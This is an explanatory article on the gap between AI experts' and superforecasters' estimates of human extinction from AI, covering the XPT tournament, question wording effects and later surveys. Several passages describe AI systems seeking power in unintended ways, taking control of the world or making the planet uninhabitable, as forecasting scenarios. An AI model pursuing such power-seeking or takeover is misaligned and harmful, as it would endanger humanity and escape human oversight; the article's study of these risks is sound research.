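# Why AI experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI

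## Who are the two groups, and what were they asked?

People who work on artificial intelligence and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies methods of prediction, asked both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Until then, people who wanted a number for such risks often used the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The XPT's organisers wanted estimates from a crowd that had debated the risks, so they put both groups on shared teams and paid for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts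 of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, each group's forecasts were still about where they had started.

The same tournament also produced figures of 6% and 1%, which are easy to confuse with these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives them as the medians for human extinction from any cause. The 6% comes from experts in several fields, only some of whom were AI experts.

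### Superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead and which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. Volunteers gave probabilities for events in the news. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers scored the volunteers and named the top 2% superforecasters. They usually used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

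Forecasters who ranked in the top 2% and earned the title of superforecaster typically kept it in later years, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If their rankings had been due to luck alone, the group would have changed much more from year to year. Superforecasters did better on tests of intelligence and political knowledge than the other forecasters, who were already well above average, and they had more open-minded habits of thought. They also spent more time on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Some of their advantage came from training in probability and working in good teams.

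The superforecasters were good at answering a fairly specific kind of question. Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, gave examples in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a certain country would see protests. The answers came within a year or two. Karger added that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability was between 20% and 80%.

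The question of extinction by 2100 differs on both counts. Suppose one person gives it a 3% chance and another 0.38%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores would be 0.0009 and about 0.00001, a difference of less than a thousandth. A record on elections and gold prices is much better evidence that someone can tell 30% from 60% than that they can tell 3% from 0.38%. The organisers knew this before they began. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

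### The AI experts

There is no test comparable to a Brier score for expertise on AI, and Karger called the notion of an expert amorphous. The organisers wrote to existential risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories. They also asked colleagues to pass the invitation on and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Research assistants sorted them by publications and work history, and when two disagreed, a third person decided.

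The expert group had 80 people: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run threats to humanity. AI had the most specialists because it had the most questions. With the 89 superforecasters, there were 169 participants. Some summaries reverse the two group sizes. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

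"AI expert" therefore means someone whose work or study gave them experience of thinking about AI, whether or not they build AI systems. Among all the experts, 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year (about four hours a week) working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the two groups differed in more than technical knowledge, and comparing them cannot by itself separate the effect of what the experts knew from the effect of what drew them to the subject.

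Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants were in many ways a convenience sample, meaning that the organisers took suitable people who were willing rather than drawing names at random from a list of all experts. The tournament took months, so willingness mattered a good deal, and Karger thought it could have biased either group. The most alarmed experts may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the danger than estimate it. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun. If many others reasoned like those three, the superforecasters who did sign up were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the gap between the full populations could be wider than the one the XPT found.

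### The tournament

Participants made their forecasts in four stages. First, each person forecast alone. Next, the organisers formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, mixing experts from all the fields, and team members compared forecasts and revised them. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to discuss their forecasts with each other, and asked for revisions again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words, and teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, with cash prizes for the winners. For the distant questions the organisers also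 paid people to predict what other participants would say (a method called reciprocal scoring), though the headline figures are people's own beliefs. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Karger and the other organisers spent about six months on definitions, because the earlier literature used "AI risk" for anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. On AI extinction, participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 3% and 0.38% figures are for 2100.

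The figure of 5,000 sets a very high bar, since a disaster that killed all but a million people would not count. Hadshar recounts that participants with low estimates stressed this point, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. Participants with higher estimates answered that an AI would not need to hunt anyone. It might use up resources that people need, or alter the planet for its own purposes, for instance by cooling it, until nobody could live there. Two people could agree completely about how dangerous AI is to cities and states and still give estimates that differ tenfold, just because they disagree about whether AI would kill the last few thousand survivors.

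A separate question covered catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million people out of a world population of about eight billion. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites a lower threshold, under which 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage is enough for a global catastrophe.

"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction, despite the tournament's name. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would cause that, but so might a collapse with no recovery or a permanent tyranny. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers defining the term simply as human extinction, but rejects this because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. An extinction that came after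 the longest history physics permits would hardly be the disaster people have in mind.

The difference matters when comparing the XPT figures with others. A participant who was sure that AI would take permanent control of the world but leave most people alive should have answered 0% to both XPT questions, and would have answered close to 100% under Ord's definition. Ord's own estimate for AI is 10% by 2120, about three times the expert median, but the two aren't directly comparable because his uses the broader definition and a date 20 years later. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, even more loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others mean wider disasters.

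### Medians, base rates and two ways of judging

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed from lowest to highest. Twenty-nine AI experts answered the extinction question for 2100, so their median of 3% is the fifteenth answer, and it would stay at 3% if the most worried expert moved from 50% to 99%. A single extreme answer can change an average much more. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, but one superforecaster in the first stage answered 21.9%. In a group of about 90, that one answer raises the average by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, which is more than 2,000 times the median. However, medians hide how much the members of each group disagreed. The experts' median of 3% means only that about half of them answered 3% or more.

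A base rate is how often a type of event has happened in the past. For example, geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids have hit the Earth over millions of years. Forecasters who start from a base rate and ask what usually happens in similar cases are taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means asking how this particular case works and what steps would lead to each possible outcome.

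Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, which participants could consult during the tournament, is a clear example of the inside view. Carlsmith considered AI systems that are highly capable and can plan and act strategically, and asked about four things that might happen by 2070, each on the assumption that the ones before it had come true:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%);
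- there are strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
- it is much harder to make ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than to make ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of those in use do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more (65%).

Multiplying 0.65, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.65 gives about 14%. Further steps, from great damage to existential catastrophe, lower this to 5%. The result depends on the individual percentages, and there is no record of past cases to derive them from.

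The outside view is hard to apply to AI because forecasters must first choose a reference class, the group of past cases to compare it with. AI could be grouped with other new technologies, none of which has so far caused human extinction, or with arrivals of more capable species, which have often gone badly for less capable ones. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) uses dozens or hundreds of classes, some giving a risk per decade and others a risk per invention. To combine them into a single number, he has to weight them partly by intuition, so the result still depends on judgement about how AI works.

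The two groups hardly disagreed where a base rate is easy to find. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the gap, that experts give higher numbers than superforecasters for any extinction risk.

### The candidate explanations

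There are seven proposed explanations for the AI gap, and more than one of them can be true. Karger warned against assuming that the right figure lies between 0.38% and 3%, since people may handle very small probabilities so badly that both groups' estimates are too high or both are too low.

- Two explanations imply that the experts' figure is too high. People who were already worried about AI may have been the likeliest to become AI experts and to join the tournament. And experts may have taken their estimates partly from one another, in which case 29 answers contain much less than 29 answers' worth of evidence.
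- Three imply that the superforecasters' figure is too low. They may lack knowledge of the technology that the experts have, or lean on base rates that fit an unprecedented event poorly, or have spent too little time on the subject.
- Two imply that the figures are a poor measure of what either group believes. The answers may depend heavily on how the organisers worded the question and on the form in which they asked for a probability. And nobody can collect a reward in 2100 for having been right, so participants had less reason than usual to be careful.

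## How large is the gap, and does it still exist?

In the XPT, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' median was about eight times as high, but the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. By 2026 the gap had probably narrowed. Superforecasters now expect powerful AI about as soon as experts do, and a newer panel of experts gives a lower probability of catastrophe than the XPT's experts did. However, that panel's forecasts are about catastrophe rather than extinction, so they don't directly update the XPT's extinction figures.

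### The 2022 forecasts

These are the XPT medians for AI. The ratio gap is the expert median divided by the superforecaster median, and the point gap is the difference between them in percentage points.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio gap | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
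| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |

The choice of measure can make the disagreement look enormous or trivial. Experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two forecasts were only 0.02 percentage points apart. As the date gets later, the ratio falls to about 8 and the difference grows to 2.62 points. The ratio is also smaller for catastrophe than for extinction, while the difference is nearly four times as large. The choice of measure also affects how AI compares with other threats. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the disagreement about AI as the largest in the tournament, but by ratio the experts and superforecasters were further apart on extinction from some other causes.

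Some of the disagreement was about timing. Of the 3% risk the experts saw by 2100, more than a third (1.1%) fell before 2050, compared with only about 8% of the superforecasters' risk. This fits with the superforecasters' view that there was only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, which assumed nothing about when AGI would come. So if the superforecasters had agreed that AGI was coming by 2070, the gap would have been smaller but most likely would not have closed.

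Most of the eightfold gap between the groups' extinction medians comes from the earlier question of whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, on which their medians differed by a factor of 5.6. Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely that group thought it was that such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. (It is rough because the same person need not be in the middle on both questions.) The estimate is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, a difference of only a factor of 1.4. The argument over whether an AI would hunt down the last survivors therefore seems to account for little of the gap.

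### When the ratio matters and when the points do

Suppose a government could fund a programme that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. By the experts' estimate, the programme would remove 0.3 percentage points of risk, saving an expected 24 million lives (0.3% of the world's eight billion people). By the superforecasters' estimate, it would remove 0.038 points and save an expected 3 million or so. If the programme costs three billion dollars, the government would pay about a thousand dollars per life even on the lower estimate, so it should go ahead whichever group is right.

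The ratio matters when other programmes compete for a fixed budget. If spending the same three billion dollars on preventing pandemics would save 10 million lives in expectation, a government that believes the experts should choose the AI programme, and one that believes the superforecasters should choose the pandemic programme. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only once, in the survey at the end of the tournament, when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks. So although their probabilities differed eightfold, the two groups disagreed much less about where the next dollar should go.

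The gap in percentage points matters more for deciding whether to accept the risk at all. A government deciding whether to allow a new kind of AI system must weigh the benefits against the added chance of disaster, which is measured in percentage points. If it would tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe this century in return for everything AI might bring, it would go ahead on the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% and refuse on the experts' 12%. For this decision, the catastrophe gap of almost 10 points is a bigger disagreement than the extinction gap at 2030, even though the two groups' extinction estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of 200.

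Ratios are also the natural measure of the evidence needed to change someone's mind. By Bayes' rule, a person moves from 0.38% to 3% after seeing evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Evidence of that strength isn't unusual in ordinary life. Moving from the superforecasters' figure for 2030 to the experts' would take evidence 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction by then, which is a lot for any argument to provide.

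### How much people within each group disagreed

Answers varied much more within each group than the medians differed between the groups. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the same tournament, reports that six of the seven participants who answered zero for AI were superforecasters. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a probability below 0.00002%, or one in five million.

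The AI experts' answers were closer together, at least when compared by ratio. Two of the 29 gave estimates far below the others, so at least two were less worried than the typical superforecaster. The rest ranged from about 0.1% to nearly 100% and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. The midpoint of that range on such a scale is 3.2%, so a median of 3% is about what an even spread would produce, and it doesn't mean that many experts believed something close to 3%. Their answers on extinction by 2030 were much further apart, differing by a factor of about ten billion.

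The superforecasters disagreed among themselves more than the experts did if disagreement is measured by ratio, but for most practical purposes the difference in percentage points matters more. A superforecaster who says one in a billion and another who says one in ten thousand are only a hundredth of a percentage point apart, and would probably support much the same policies. Two experts who say 1% and 50% differ by a factor of only fifty, but one thinks humanity will almost certainly survive AI and the other thinks extinction is as likely as survival.

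In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, a far larger pool than the XPT's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version of their question, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. A policymaker who had no idea which of these researchers to trust, and gave them all equal weight, would use the mean. Comparing only medians may therefore leave out much of what worries AI researchers.

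Members of the public also answered the XPT's questions in a survey. Their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, much closer to the experts' figures than to the superforecasters'. This doesn't count as support for the experts, because the public's answers to such questions can change enormously with the wording.

### Estimates of extinction since 2022

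Most newer estimates of extinction, or of something close to it, come from people who were not chosen to represent AI experts or superforecasters in general. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project for which the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the world economy or the population at a small fraction of its present size. The groups' median estimates for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%. As in the XPT, the groups differed by a smaller factor on the less extreme outcome (32 instead of 167) but by more percentage points (31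 instead of 20). Because the institute chose people who disagreed, their figures show how far apart informed people can be, but not whether the typical expert and the typical superforecaster have moved since 2022.

People who work on preventing such disasters still give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a survey before a summit on the subject, and their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. In September 2026, CBS News reported that an Anthropic researcher saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", and Tom's Hardware gives the period as the next ten years. This one person's estimate is several times the XPT experts' median for the whole century.

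Not all good forecasters give low numbers. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Thirteen of its members together put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover could leave most people alive, so this is not an estimate of extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasting skill leads people to dismiss the danger.

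Surveys about policy are less useful for measuring the gap. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but a researcher could hold that view whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

### What the 2026 panel found

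The best recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about catastrophe from AI, using the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The experts gave one set of forecasts with no assumption about AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026) and others for particular scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

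| Median expert's probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

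The 5% with no assumption is less than half of the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, but the two figures come from different people. The 277 experts who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 research staff at policy think tanks and 60 economists, so computer scientists and people from industry made up less than half. The LEAP experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, while the XPT's experts, drawn from several fields, had put it at 20%. A less pessimistic panel would produce both differences, even if no individual expert had changed their mind about AI.

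The institute's summary of the wave gives the experts' medians for AI catastrophe but not the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters' figure for 2100 were still 2.13%, the experts' median would have fallen from 5.6 times theirs to 2.3 times, and the difference from 9.9 percentage points to 2.9. All of that narrowing would come from the lower expert figure, which may be due to the change of panel. It seems more likely that the superforecasters have raised their estimate, given how much they have changed their views about the technology.

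Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a less severe kind of harm. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

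Someone can consistently think that an event that kills 50 people is likely and that one that kills 800 million is very unlikely. Some LEAP forecasters explained that they expected early disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The groups largely agree that serious harm is coming, so if they still disagree about catastrophe, they probably disagree about how far the harm would spread before someone stopped it.

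Experts and superforecasters have also come to agree about how quickly AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers LEAP's eighth wave in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The superforecasters' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. That is about double the chance superforecasters gave for 2050 in the XPT, though the XPT used a different test for AGI and included different people.

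Even within LEAP, the superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact faster than the experts. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by more than half in nine months. The superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

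Although the superforecasters have come to expect more powerful AI, about 70% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. In 2022, a superforecaster could give a low estimate of the risk because AI seemed unlikely to become very powerful for a long time. One who gives a low estimate now, and who shares the group's typical view of AGI, must have another reason to think that powerful AI will not kill hundreds of millions of people.

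## How much do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction from AI in a different form, their median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. AI researchers' answers also depend on wording, but in a large experiment their median changed only by a factor of two. Neither result explains the gap in the XPT by itself, because AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same form. A badly chosen form could make both groups' estimates far too high or far too low without changing the ratio between them, so it could explain the gap only if it affected the two groups differently. It may have done so, but probably not enough to account for most of an eightfold difference.

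### The public's two answers

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform that supplies research participants. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is lower than the newborn's chance of becoming president. The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million.

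At least one of these answers must be very wrong, and the second looks too low. If the risk of extinction from all causes stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity would last about a billion years on average, several times as long as mammals have existed so far. Both groups in the XPT put the risk from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, 600 times as high. So the list of rare events probably made many people's estimates too low, and can't simply have corrected an inflated estimate.

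The first answers may well have been too high, though. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people knew roughly which causes of death were common and which were rare, but greatly overestimated the rare ones when asked for numbers. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Someone who rarely thinks about small probabilities may say 15% and mean only "unlikely".

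The second survey introduced the list of examples and the "1 in X" format together, so its results don't show which had the larger effect. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One thought the format was enough to explain the change, since people mostly see odds with things like lotteries and percentages with things like elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounded low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounded high, although they are the same. Another suspected the examples, and suggested giving some people the rare events as percentages and others the "1 in X" format with only everyday events, such as a die landing on five. Research on health risks suggests that the format has some effect of its own. People perceive a "1 in X" risk as higher than the same risk written with larger numbers, so 1 in 200 seems worse than 5 in 1,000.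 Someone who wants to describe a risk as tiny may therefore choose a very large X.

Karger and his colleagues asked the public again, this time leaving the smallest probabilities off the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, their answer is closer to choosing "least likely" than to giving an estimate, and its size depends on what else is on the list. Karger didn't say how many people did this, so we can't conclude that it explains the whole fall from 2%.

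Percentages can be just as hard to interpret. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, many people would give a probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. The public's 2% estimate in the XPT is therefore weak evidence of what the public believes, and even weaker evidence about the actual risk from AI.

Comparison figures can still help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. This was only one guess by one person, and the lightning figure helped because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. It is much less clear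 how anyone would use the lightning figure to judge the risk from AI.

### Three wordings for AI researchers

There is better evidence about people who know the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which tested the effect of wording. Each researcher received one of three versions of the extinction question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

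| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version should have produced lower answers than the first, because it covers only extinction that results from people losing control of advanced AI. The first covers any extinction caused by AI advances, including through people deliberately using AI to kill. Yet the second version had twice the median and a higher mean. A difference in means of this size would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and a 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The most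 likely reason for the difference is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people tend to treat what they can easily imagine as more probable.

The time limit had much less effect, leaving the median at 5% and lowering the mean by less than two percentage points. Perhaps the researchers thought that nearly all the danger would come in the next century. Or perhaps many of them had a general level of worry about AI and gave the same number whatever the period. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, but if it's the second, comparisons between risks by 2050 and risks by 2100 would be unreliable.

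A fourth question had the researchers enter their answers differently. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that very powerful AI would exist, so the mean ought to have been at least about as high as in the other versions, but it was only about half to two thirds as high. People may be more careful when they have to divide up 100%, because every point they give to disaster has to come from another outcome.

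The same researchers were even more sensitive to wording when they forecast how fast AI would progress. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks better than people by 2047, but they didn't reach a 50% chance for all occupations until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a difference of nearly 70 years is hard to justify. For tasks, researchers asked to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put it 34 years away.

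The way a question is asked clearly affects AI researchers too, but the effects that Grace and colleagues measured on extinction estimates were about a factor of two, far less than 600,000. The test was also much milder. No version gave the researchers a list of rare events or asked for odds, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted to the treatment that the public received. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and practice with numbers might protect researchers from its effect. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and so seem unlikely to give radically lower ones after seeing more examples. This second argument is not very strong, because people who are worried about AI have a reason to think about it more, and thinking about AI for years doesn't give anyone practice in telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

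### What counts as the bad outcome

All three versions of the question in the experiment covered "disempowerment" as well as extinction, while the XPT question covered only extinction. The researchers' median of 5% and the XPT experts' 3% therefore answer different questions. Grace and colleagues didn't test a version about extinction alone, so their results don't show how much of the 5% is due to including disempowerment.

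The effect of asking about a less extreme outcome is easier to see within the XPT, because the same people answered both questions. The AI experts' median rose from 3% for extinction to 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity, a factor of 4, and the superforecasters' median rose by a factor of 5.6. News reports often omit this distinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers who calculate the risk of human extinction, then in the next sentence gives odds of 10%, 20% or more for "AI catastrophe".

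The largest change came in the institute's 2023 project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Participants also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These included human extinction and cases in which AI, through misuse or because it pursued the wrong goals, cut the population by at least half and caused a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that something of this kind would happen, about 1.3 times the sceptics' 30%.

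Here the change in the question doubled one group's estimate and multiplied the other's by 250. It changed both the outcome and the period, and the longer period probably had the larger effect. The sceptics had given only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, so a less extreme outcome alone had not brought them near 30%. Karger took the result to mean that the groups disagree mostly about when AI will become dangerous, and a better-worded question about 2100 would not remove that disagreement.

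### The list of earlier estimates

Participants in the XPT saw other people's estimates, but not the list of rare events that the public saw. The background material for the AI questions gave seven earlier forecasts: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. These could have anchored participants' answers, because people tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, even if the number is a poor guide.

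One critic of the tournament argued that the list of seven figures shown to participants explains part of the gap. Four of the figures were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' final median was 3%. The critic thought the experts were reluctant to stray far from the listed figures, while the superforecasters were better at resisting them and noticed that most came from people connected with effective altruism, who might share the same biases. At least one participant thought the list had instead held estimates down. This person had put the risk at 22%, and suspected that others saw the 10% figure as the most alarmist view that was still respectable and didn't want to go above it.

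There are two problems with the idea that anchoring kept the AI experts' estimates high. First, the experts might have given similar figures without seeing the list of earlier forecasts, because many of those came from the same sort of people. Second, anchoring should produce a cluster of answers near the anchor, but the experts' answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Some experts may have stayed close to 5% because they had just read that figure, but evidently most did not.

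The experts also moved away from the list as the tournament went on. Their median fell from 6% in the first stage, when they forecast alone, to 3% by the end. If the list influenced them, it probably did so most at the start, when the gap was wider.

### Could the wording have affected the two groups differently?

The superforecasters read the same question and the same seven estimates as the experts, and their median was 0.38%. If asking in percentages had inflated everyone's answers a thousandfold, the corrected figures would be 0.003% for the experts and 0.00038% for the superforecasters. The experts' figure would still be about eight times as high, but the gap in percentage points would be a thousand times smaller. On the superforecasters' corrected figure, a three-billion-dollar programme that cuts the risk by a tenth would cost about a million dollars per life saved, instead of a thousand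 dollars. An error shared by both groups could therefore matter more for policy than their disagreement, although it would not explain why they disagree.

For the form of the question to explain the whole gap between the two groups, it would have to inflate the experts' answers eight times as much as the superforecasters'. That is a small effect compared with the one on the public, whose median fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question was asked differently. If the same change lowered the experts' median by one order of magnitude, from 3% to 0.3%, and left the superforecasters' median unchanged, the experts would end up slightly below the superforecasters.

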